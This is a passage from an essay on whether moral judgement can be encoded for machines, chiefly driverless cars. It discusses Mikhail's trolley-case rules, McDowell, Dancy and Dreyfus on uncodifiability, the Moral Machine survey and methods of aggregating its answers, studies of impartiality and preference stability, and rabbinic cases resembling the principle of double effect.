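| Means | Throwing the switch, which turns the train | Taking hold of the man and throwing him, so that the train hits him |
| Batteries among the means | None | Three: the touching, the throwing and the impact |
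| Side effects | The train hits the man on the side track (battery) and he dies (homicide) | The man dies (homicide) |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

In the switch case, the five men are safe as soon as the train turns. The train hits the man on the side track only later, and hitting him does not help save them. All three conditions hold, provided that five lives outweigh one and the bystander has no harmless way to save the five. In the footbridge case, the five are safe only because the train has hit the man, so the first condition fails regardless of how many lives are saved.

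The man's death is a side effect in both cases. Whoever throws him needs his body to stop the train, but doesn't need him to die, and could consistently hope he survives. A rule that prohibited only intentional killing would therefore allow throwing him. In Mikhail's theory, the prohibition on battery separates the two cases.

A programmer could check the first condition fairly mechanically by removing the one man from the scene and running the plan again. Turning the train still saves the five if nobody is on the side track, but the footbridge plan fails because it needs a man to throw.

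### How well the rules fit

Mikhail first tested the contrast between the switch and the push in 1998, with the psychologists Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far two sets of answers differ, was 29.0 for the 40 responses. It would have been 40 if everyone had allowed the switch and nobody had allowed the push. Several people were puzzled by their own answers, and one wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario".

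He later widened the set to twelve cases, each changing one element of the diagram. In one, throwing the switch would kill a man to save expensive railway equipment, so the good no longer outweighs the bad. In another, the bystander cares nothing for the five and throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track. The physical events are the same as in the ordinary switch case, so a formula that scored only the physical outcome would treat the two cases alike, but the rules forbid this one because the killing is now his goal.

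*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reported the largest early test, which drew about 5,000 participants through a website. Mikhail was one of the researchers. Of those who saw the relevant case first, 89% judged it permissible for a passenger named Denise to turn the train, and 11% judged it permissible for a man named Frank to push someone off the bridge.

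Those two cases differ in several ways, including physical contact, so the researchers added a closer pair. Ned faces the Loop case, where only a man's body can stop the train. Oscar has the same choice, except that a heavy object will stop the train and the man happens to be standing in front of it. Both throw a switch, causing one death and preventing five, but only Ned uses the man as a means to stop the train. Visitors judged Ned's act permissible 56% of the time and Oscar's 72%.

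Double effect predicts the direction of this difference, and physical contact cannot explain it. But the rules forbid what Ned does, and a majority allowed it. Majorities also accepted the loop case in the 42-country data and the trapdoor version of the footbridge case in Greene's experiment. The principle of double effect evidently describes one influence on people's judgements, but a machine that enforced it as a strict ban would contradict most people in the loop case. One could repair the theory by letting each battery add to the case against an act. Footbridge has three batteries among its means and the loop has one, which puts the two cases in the right order. But the rule then becomes a weighted sum whose weights somebody has to find.

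Hauser and colleagues found that people in all 33 demographic groups large enough for the main test judged Denise and Frank differently. For Ned and Oscar, the gap was 19 percentage points among both Catholics and people with no religion, so a principle that Catholic theologians worked out seems to describe nonreligious people's judgements just as well. The sample is too narrow to support a claim about all humans, because roughly five in six of those who judged the first pair were in the United States and the site was in English. Barrett and colleagues' results from the Himba and Yasawa also give reason to doubt that rules centred on intention hold everywhere.

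The most useful result for the inheritance argument is that people often failed to explain their verdicts. The researchers asked people who had allowed Denise's act and condemned Frank's to say why. They set aside answers that were blank or that added facts to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Of the remaining 330, 70% failed to identify any factual difference between the cases that could account for the two verdicts, although the coders would have accepted any real difference, even the agent's sex. Even among people who had read moral philosophy, only 41% gave an adequate answer, compared with 27% of the rest. For Ned and Oscar, 20 of the 23 usable explanations failed.

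Most people whose verdicts followed a pattern could not state it. We would expect this equally if they had no rules or if their rules were tacit, like the rule for forming the plural of "wug", so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Some psychologists accept this pattern of judgements but not the moral grammar proposed to explain it. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that much of the pattern comes from how people attribute cause and intention in general. On their account, the distinction between means and side effects matters because it changes how intentional a harm seems. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that philosophers build their explicit principles from such reactions to cases, which would explain why the principles look complicated and peculiar. If they are right, an engineer has fewer moral rules to write but has to model how people assign causes and intentions, which is not much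 easier.

### Why McDowell thinks no code will do

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) is the standard source for uncodifiability. In McDowell's example, a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong because somebody else has a right that matters more. A truly kind person has to recognise those occasions, so kindness requires fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity to what situations require, something like a form of perception. He thinks that "to an unprejudiced eye" reducing it to rules should look implausible. However subtle the code, its own author would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically seemed wrong.

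One of McDowell's examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Both the party and her friend's trouble could motivate her, but she acts well because she sees her friend's trouble as what matters here. McDowell denies that anyone could rank concerns in advance in a way that would pick out the right one in every situation.

Mikhail's natural reply is that people have a formula for moral judgement but aren't conscious of it. McDowell answered this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Any number of correct answers is compatible with a mistake at the next step, so correct answers never establish that a hidden rule is guiding him. According to McDowell, our confidence that a pupil will go on correctly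 rests on people sharing a sense of what is similar to what. The hidden formula also makes moral education harder to understand. Children see a few examples, with some talk about them, and then cope with new situations. If they needed a universal formula for this, they would have to guess it.

This argument is too weak to support the inheritance argument. McDowell intends it to apply even to adding 2, which a pocket calculator does without sharing anybody's sense of similarity. If the argument doesn't show that arithmetic is uncomputable, it can't show that morality is. McDowell also allows that there might be good scientific grounds for positing a physiological mechanism behind someone's behaviour, but he denies that the mechanism would capture the person's understanding of what she is doing. That bears on whether a machine could judge as people do, but not on whether it could reach the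 same verdicts.

McDowell's remark about codes and their authors is a prediction about rules that people write by hand, and Goodall's example of a car stuck behind a branch supports it by showing that a short list of rules will fail. The essay *Virtues and rules* observes that attacks on "mechanical" rules are among "the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy". Some of these attacks work only against crude codes without exceptions, and Mikhail's code is not one of those. But his rules don't refute McDowell, because they cover only harm to strangers near railway lines. McDowell was writing about how to live, which includes questions that the law of battery doesn't address, such as when to leave a party.

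McDowell's point about learning is harder to answer. If pupils can extend a few examples correctly to new cases because they share a human nature with their teachers, a machine without that nature might extend them differently. Systems that learn moral judgement from examples test this possibility.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell, holding that any fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but in the particularists' example, as Cullity (2018) puts it, the enjoyment of cruelty "actually counts against it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose being funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Philosophers call this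 view holism about reasons. Dancy takes it to support moral particularism, which denies that morality depends on principles.

The cost function for the branch in the road assumed the opposite. It charged 5 for crossing the double line, whatever else was happening. Suppose a police officer is waving traffic across. Crossing is now the right thing to do, and the same feature should count in its favour. A programmer can arrange this by replacing 5*L* with

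5*L*(1 − 2*P*)

where *P* is 1 if an officer is directing the car over the line and 0 if not. Crossing then costs 5 on an ordinary day and earns 5 when the officer waves. The feature has changed sides, exactly as Dancy says it can, and it has done so according to a rule. Holism therefore doesn't show that there are no rules. Cullity makes the general point that the two claims are logically independent, and that some philosophers hold only one of them.

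Particularists reply that the exceptions never run out. The officer might be an actor on a film set, or might be waving to a friend. Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) describes their position as the claim that nobody can state in finite terms either when a fact gives a reason or how several reasons combine into a verdict. On this view, morality cannot be codified, but the support for the view is weak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one chief motive for it is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history and no principle has won wide agreement. But linguists have not finished a complete grammar of English either, and few people conclude that English has no grammar.

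Most philosophers on both sides also accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If crossing the line is right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, something else about the two days must be different. It follows that some function, however long, leads from a complete description of a situation to a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally agree such a function would not count as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. That is a fair objection in moral philosophy, but a car could use the function to make decisions even if it explained nothing. A trained neural network is this kind of function, and Dancy's arguments don't rule out a network that comes close enough to the right one.

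### Skill without rules, and killer robots

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption of early artificial intelligence researchers that a computer could reproduce intelligent human behaviour by following formal rules. He thought that skill was the counterexample. In later work, he and his brother Stuart described how learner drivers change gear at the speed their instructor has told them, while experienced drivers go by the sound and feel of the engine and would do worse if they stopped to think about rules. He believed that ethical maturity was a similar skill.

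This is a convincing description of what skilled people experience, and it fits Haidt's account of intuition. But it doesn't show that no rule describes what they do. The rule for plurals describes a fluent speaker's speech even though she never consults it. Dreyfus's case about engineering was stronger, since hand-written rules did prove a poor way to reproduce perception and skill, and the move of Tesla and Waymo towards learned driving partly vindicates him. By 1992, when he reissued the book, he was discussing neural networks, which learn without anyone giving them rules. He argued that a network would generalise from its experience as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a body like ours. This argument resembles McDowell's point about pupils and, unlike the one about rules, applies to present-day systems.

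Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser brought these ideas together in 2015 in an argument against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets it out in three lines:

1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

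Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. They say that their claims, if correct, "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity", whereas many complaints about such weapons concern faulty targeting, which engineers may fix. They rely on McDowell, Dancy and others for the second line. They don't commit themselves on what moral judgement requires instead (perhaps consciousness or practical wisdom), but they cite Dreyfus to support the view that a computer could not have it.

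The first line has the same weakness as step 4 of the inheritance argument. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine can infer its own principles from sample cases. It also mentions copying a human brain in silicon, which would need no moral principles. The word "codifiable" has two meanings here. If it means that people can write the principles down, the first line is false of machines that learn. The first line is true if "codifiable" means only that some computable function would be enough, but McDowell and Dancy have given little reason to believe the second line in that sense.

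Purves and his co-authors have a separate objection to machines that behave well. They distinguish empirical mistakes (misreading the facts), practical mistakes (such as acting too late) and moral mistakes, and concede that machines might make fewer of the first two. An example in Philosophical Disquisitions compares a human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Purves and his co-authors would still object to the weapon because it doesn't act for the right reasons, which they think the ethics of war demands. But they allow that a large enough gain in accuracy, which presumably matters a great deal to the people in the line of fire, could outweigh this objection. The objection doesn't depend on morality being uncodifiable, since it would stand even if somebody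 had written a perfect moral code.

### Who describes the scene

Mikhail's volunteers read a paragraph that told them, with complete certainty, how many men were on each track, what would kill them and what would save them. His conversion rules start from descriptions like this, in which the people, the harms and the choices have already been identified. In a self-driving car, the software has to produce such a description from the scene around it before it can apply the rules.

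*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes a 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. The car's software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Because a prohibition on battery protects persons, software that could not consistently identify a person could not have reliably applied even a flawless version of Mikhail's rules.

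Better perception would remove part of the difficulty, and perception has improved a good deal since 2018. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, think part would remain. Any machine that follows a rule against harming people has to recognise who counts, foresee the results of its actions, and rate those results as good or bad, and they doubt that sensors could ever measure whether a result is good or bad. Mikhail's third step, which marks each effect as good or bad, is easy when the effects are deaths but much harder when a car frightens a cyclist or blocks an ambulance for ten seconds.

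Unlike the trolley stories, where outcomes are certain, driving also involves risks. Passing a cyclist slightly too close usually injures nobody, so the diagram would contain no battery. For risks, Mikhail uses a negligence test that the American lawyer Henry Terry proposed in the early twentieth century. For a driver who crosses the double line to give a cyclist room, its five variables are the chance of a collision, the value of what a collision would destroy, the value of the cyclist's safety, the chance that crossing will secure it, and the chance that the cyclist would be hurt otherwise. The test specifies the five numbers a programmer needs but not how to estimate them, which courts normally leave to a jury.

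Double effect itself would seldom decide a case on the road, because almost every injury that a car might cause is a side effect. If a car swerves away from a child and hits a cyclist, hitting the cyclist does nothing to save the child. A rare exception is a car with failed brakes that steers into a motorcyclist to slow itself down. In the other cases, the verdict depends on whether the good effects outweigh the bad, and Mikhail's rules don't cover how many broken legs are as bad as a death, or whether a child's life should count for more than an old man's.

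## The Moral Machine: a formula fitted to millions of crash choices

Mikhail's rules don't specify how much a child's life should count against an old man's. An engineer who needs a number could ask the public and fit a formula to the answers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, began with a simpler question, whether a driverless car should ever sacrifice its own passenger. They ran six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

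In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. People still approved of sacrificing passengers to save more people when they imagined a relative in the car with them, though less strongly. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative in this way was only 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

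Economists call this a social dilemma because people want everyone to follow a rule but are tempted to exempt themselves. Governments often solve such dilemmas by law, as when they require vaccination before school, but the respondents disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off buying cars that crash less often. All these answers concerned cars that nobody could buy in 2015, and the researchers expected opinion to shift. Still, the same people said that cars should sacrifice their passengers and that their own car should not, so an engineer who wants to copy their intuitions has to choose between the two.

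### Forty million decisions

Those surveys varied only one or two features at a time. A dozen features can combine into millions of crashes, far more than an ordinary survey can cover, so the three researchers and several colleagues turned the survey into an online game. They launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016, and people shared it widely. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

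Each dilemma shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The researchers studied nine factors, six of which concern the victims: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six factors and one entirely random. The software sets the three situational factors at random throughout.

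This randomness lets the researchers isolate the effect of each factor. They measure it with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of a choice when one feature changes. For age, they compare how often visitors spared young characters with how often they spared elderly ones. In some dilemmas the young characters were jaywalking, in others they were passengers, and in others the car had to swerve to save them. Because these details were random, they balance out on average. The AMCE for age was 0.49, so the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for the young. Since one group had to die, visitors must have spared the young about three times in four.

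The other two very strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally, women, fit people and people of high status, and they had weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Among individual characters, they spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

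An AMCE is an average, so different patterns of preference can produce the same value. A value of 0.49 could mean that nearly everyone leans towards the young, or that 49% of visitors always spare the young and the rest choose at random. An AMCE also doesn't measure how much more people value one life than another. People who choose a young patient over an old one nine times in ten don't necessarily think the young patient's life is worth nine times as much.

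Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine AMCEs were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Its respondents favoured the young, women, fit people and people of high status more strongly than respondents elsewhere, and they put less weight on sparing humans over pets.

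Some of the variation follows conditions in each country. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from more unequal countries distinguished more between rich and poor victims. Awad and colleagues suggest that seeing rules broken without punishment, or meeting inequality every day, may shape people's moral preferences. These are correlations between countries, and the researchers do not claim to have found the cause. The correlations support the idea that culture determines how much weight people give to different moral considerations, which Curry and colleagues suspected but could not measure.

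Religious belief made little difference to visitors' choices. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, including how religious they were. For each standard deviation of religiosity, visitors were 0.09% more inclined to spare humans over animals. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues add that more religious visitors were slightly less inclined to favour the law-abiding and the fit, and slightly more inclined to favour pedestrians. Very religious and non-religious visitors leaned the same way on all nine factors.

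Religion could still have a large influence on moral judgement. Every dilemma in the game is about who gets killed, so the game doesn't test intuitions about purity or desecration, where Haidt's account suggests the differences would be largest. The question about religiosity also put devout Catholics and devout Muslims at the same end of one scale, so opposite effects of their religions could cancel out.

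### Choices at the wheel

Visitors to the website could study each drawing for as long as they liked. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a simulated car at Osnabrück University in Germany. Most were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and drove down a foggy suburban road until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane, then used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. There were 17 kinds of obstacle, including objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Drivers had four seconds to choose in one set of trials and one second in another.

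The researchers tested whether a value-of-life model could predict the choices. Such a model gives each kind of obstacle a single number, *v*, and the chance that a driver spares *A* and hits *B* depends only on the difference:

chance of sparing *A* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>))

The full model also includes small adjustments for the lane. In the slow trials, the estimated value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers would spare the boy over the man 65.5% of the time.

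In the slow trials, this model correctly predicted 91.6% of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs did slightly worse, at 89.3%, because it had too little data for each pair. When drivers had one second to choose, the value-of-life model's accuracy fell to 80.8%. Drivers also made more plain mistakes, hitting the obstacle when the other lane was empty in 12% of fast trials, compared with 2.8% of slow ones. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that simple value-of-life models are good enough for real cars, and that under severe time pressure an algorithm may well choose better than a driver.

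The model fits the data impressively well, but mostly because of easy choices. A simpler model, which sorted obstacles into five categories (nothing, objects, animals, single humans and groups), scored 91.2% with only seven fitted numbers. It gives every single human the same value, so it can't be used to predict whether drivers would spare the boy or the man. Most of the 91% therefore reflects agreement that people come before dogs and dogs before objects, a ranking an engineer could have written down without an experiment. The first model sometimes did badly when the choice was between two people. It gave men a slightly higher value than women, but drivers in the slow trials sacrificed the man in four of the five direct comparisons, which are too few to establish anything.

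The researchers also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time. Excluding people whom a model predicts poorly inflates its measured accuracy, but the effect here was small. Even if the model had been wrong about all 27 of these people's slow trials, its accuracy would have been about 89%.

### From survey answers to a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned the Moral Machine answers into a procedure for deciding what a car should do. The procedure covers cases that a list of average preferences can't settle, such as a young jaywalker in one lane and two law-abiding pensioners in the other. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters.

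First, they fit a separate formula to each voter. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and gives each feature a weight. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers assume that voters are not fully consistent, but that they pick the higher-scoring outcome more often when the gap between the scores is larger. A computer searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable. Next, the researchers average each weight over all the voters. They can do this long before any car is on the road. In a crash, the car scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where the car cannot avoid harm and the law doesn't determine what to do.

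Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose three voters weigh two features, the number of people spared and the number of young people among them. Two voters give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The third voter gives them weights of 0 and 4. A car must kill either two old people or one child.

| | Weight on numbers | Weight on youth | Score for sparing the two old people | Score for sparing the child | Choice |
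|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | The old people |
| Second voter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | The old people |
| Third voter | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | The child |
| Averaged weights | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 | The child |

A majority would spare the old people, but averaging the weights would spare the child, because the third voter's weight is larger than the other two combined. In the model that Noothigattu and colleagues use, voters sometimes waver. A voter picks the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time when the gap in scores is 1, and almost always when it is 4. The old people would therefore still win a majority, with 56% of the votes on average.

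The weights don't necessarily measure how strongly voters feel, so this result is hard to defend on the ground that strong feelings should count for more than mild ones. Voters only clicked on pictures, and the fitting procedure gives large weights to people whose choices follow one feature very consistently. The third voter may care deeply about children or may just have applied a simple rule without much thought. Voters who understood the system could also exploit it. If the first two each answered so consistently that their weight on numbers rose to 3, the average would be 2, and the old people would win by 4 to 3⅓. Michael Feffer and colleagues examine the averaging method in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) and question whether it is fair to minorities, including when voters answer strategically.

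The conflict seems to be rare in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the choice produced by the averaged weights with the result of a vote among the individual formulas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

Those figures show that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual formulas describe the voters. The average voter had answered about 14 questions, fewer than the 23 weights in the formula, so many different sets of weights would fit the answers equally well. The researchers acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. A related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes surplus food, is a better test of the method. Donors, volunteers and staff judged which organisation should receive a donation, and many answered up to 100 questions. The fitted formulas predicted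 their answers with about 90% accuracy. A weighted sum can therefore predict a person's judgements on a narrow question accurately if the person answers enough questions. This counts against the inheritance argument's claim that nobody can formalise such judgements, although the project covered food donations rather than crashes.

### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die, and could not say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose, for example, between a policy of killing men to save women and the reverse, and 87.7% chose to save women. The other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most popular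 answer on age, fitness and status. The only exception was the question of whether to save more people or fewer.

In a further study, Bigman and Gray asked people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other also used people's age, sex and status. About 90% chose the first. Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

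Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in a published reply that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Equal treatment could just as well have been described as killing children and old people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in their second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The reply also reports unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could move a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 people, the middle was the most common position for sex and fitness, but most still favoured the young. On status, visitors had favoured the rich in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

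The sliders are good evidence, but each began at an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. More than 99% moved at least one slider, but they may have left others where they were.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, identify a further problem with the third option. Instructing a car to treat victims equally, regardless of their personal characteristics, doesn't specify what it should do. They gave 102 people three concrete versions: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. People chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, compared with 67% for random choice, which the Etzionis recommended, and 61% for alternating.

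The answers also depended on the kind of victim. About 90% of choices were impartial between a man and a woman and 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% between a child and an elderly person. The sample was small, but taken with the other two studies it suggests that most people do not want sex or status to affect a car's choice and are divided over age. Leaving out sex, fitness and status would make one part of an engineer's job easier, because the formula would be shorter and the car would not need sensors that can identify a person's occupation.

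### Who answered, and how firmly

Most of the visitors who described themselves were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers should not treat the results as society's final word. When they reweighted the American respondents to match the census on sex, age, income and education, every preference kept its direction and rank except the very weak one between passengers and pedestrians. This is reassuring about the United States, but reweighting cannot represent people who never use the internet, or correct for the possibility that people who enjoy moral puzzles answer them differently from other people.

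Noothigattu's method also represents countries unevenly, because it gives every voter the same influence whatever their country. The countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so a worldwide average mostly reflects the places where the game was popular. Averaging within each country would avoid this, but a car would then need new moral weights whenever it crossed a border.

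Even with a perfect sample, people might not hold the preferences they report. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions up to ten times over two weeks about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours afterwards. The researchers hid six such repeated cases among the 60 in each session and changed the layout to make them harder to notice.

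In the larger of the two studies, people gave the same answer to easy cases about 99% of the time. On controversial cases, across both studies, they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. The studies were small, with 30 and 82 people, but an earlier experiment on trolley problems had found a similar rate of reversals. Formulas fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions also made noticeably different predictions. This inconsistency limits how well any machine could match human verdicts. If a woman gives her usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, a machine that always predicts that answer will be right 86% of the time, and no formula based on the same facts about the patients can do better.

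Noothigattu and colleagues had anticipated inconsistent answers and expected averaging to cancel out most of the noise. That is a reasonable expectation for random changes of mind, and Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether averages across many people are also unstable. But averaging, even over many more respondents, does not remove an influence that pushes everyone the same way, as a question's wording can, and it does not show an engineer which wording to use. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77% wanted equal treatment of young and old. The figure was 61% in their second study and 41% in the one by Paulo and colleagues, each of which described the option differently.

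Some changes of setting matter less. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual-reality driving with written descriptions of the same kind of dilemma and found only minor differences in people's choices.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of formula. Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). The interviewees weighed the patients' characteristics differently and reached their decisions in different ways, some using shortcuts to simplify the choice. Suppose someone gives the kidney to whichever patient has more dependants, and looks at life expectancy only to break a tie. A weighted sum can imitate this by giving dependants a very large weight, but it will fail if the person drops the rule whenever one patient is close to death. Keswani and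 colleagues warn that a model of the wrong type will be less accurate and give people less reason to trust it. Other types of formula can include exceptions and thresholds, but they need more answers from each person, and 14 answers were already too few for the weighted sum.

### What people prefer and what is right

The philosopher Hubert Etienne argued in 2021 that even if researchers solved all these problems and knew exactly what the public preferred, it would be a fallacy to compute from such data how cars ought to behave. LaCroix similarly objects that researchers treat survey data as a substitute for moral facts when they use the Moral Machine answers as a benchmark and score an algorithm by how close it comes to the average response. Others have since scored language models in the same way.

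Tae Wan Kim and colleagues, in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), observe that Noothigattu's team claims only that its system makes "credible" decisions, and that nothing connects a credible decision with an ethical one. They also point out that the Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity. The designers made that ethical choice before anyone took the survey. If they were right to leave out race regardless of public opinion, then some moral questions should not be settled by survey, and someone has to decide which ones.

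The method maximises what economists call utility, but that does not justify it on classical utilitarian grounds. Classical utilitarians want to maximise the total benefit to everyone an action affects, whereas the fitted formulas measure which outcome onlookers prefer. In the example of the three voters, the calculation does not include how much the two old people want to go on living.

Noothigattu and colleagues reply that their system is a fallback, to which engineers can add legal and ethical principles as society agrees on them. They also cite a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may produce better moral judgements than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. But mistakes can cancel out only if people do not share them. For example, averaging the choices of Moral Machine visitors preserved their bias towards executives over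 homeless people, which they rejected when they saw the slider.

Awad and colleagues make a more modest and more defensible claim for their survey. They say that governments should know what the public prefers, without saying that they should follow it, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules offend them. On this view, a government can learn from a survey that a rule will be unpopular, but that doesn't show the rule is wrong. The German government's ethics commission had ruled out any distinction by age in 2017, a year before the results appeared. Awad and colleagues advise officials who take that position to prepare an explanation for when a driverless car kills a child to spare someone older.

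## Religious law applied to driverless cars

A government that overrules public opinion about crashes needs another source for its rule, and for many people the natural source is their religion. Rabbis have spent some two thousand years writing down rules, exceptions and precedents in halakha, Jewish religious law. Muslim jurists have done much the same in fiqh, the human work of deriving rulings from Islamic sources. It is therefore odd, at least for Judaism and Islam, that the inheritance argument includes religion among the things that can't be formally encoded. The Mecelle, a civil code that Ottoman jurists compiled between 1869 and 1876, opens with about a hundred legal maxims, most a single line long.

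One of those maxims tells a judge to choose the lesser of two evils, while another forbids removing a harm by causing a similar one. The two can conflict in a trolley problem, where the decision depends on which takes priority. *Writing a Moral Code* (2018) points out that the Torah, like most collections of laws, rarely ranks its own rules, so rabbis have had to debate what to do when two of them conflict. Someone programming a driverless car needs the ranking before the conflict arises.

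### The siege and the arrow

In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), the American rabbi Daniel Nevins recounts a case from the Tosefta, an early collection of rabbinic law. Attackers threaten to kill a group of people unless they hand over one person to die. The Tosefta forbids handing anyone over unless the attackers name the person they want. Later rabbis disagreed about whether naming was enough or the named person must also deserve death. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, took the stricter view.

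If the group refuses, everyone in it is killed, including the person they would not hand over. The *Lechem Mishneh*, a commentary on Maimonides, justifies refusing on the grounds that the attackers might relent. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham discusses this answer in his lecture *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life* and points out that the hard case is the one where everyone is certain to die. He adds that the standard explanations of the ruling rest on a principle against handing people over, not only on doubt about what the attackers will do.

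Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, a twentieth-century authority known as the Hazon Ish, compared the siege with a case in which an arrow is flying towards a crowd and a bystander can deflect it, but it will then kill one person standing elsewhere. He thought this might be permitted. He reasoned that deflecting the arrow is by its nature an act of rescue, with the death as a side effect, whereas handing someone over is a cruel act of killing, and the others survive only because of what the attackers do next. This distinction closely resembles the principle of double effect. He died in 1953, so he drew it before Foot published her trolley paper.

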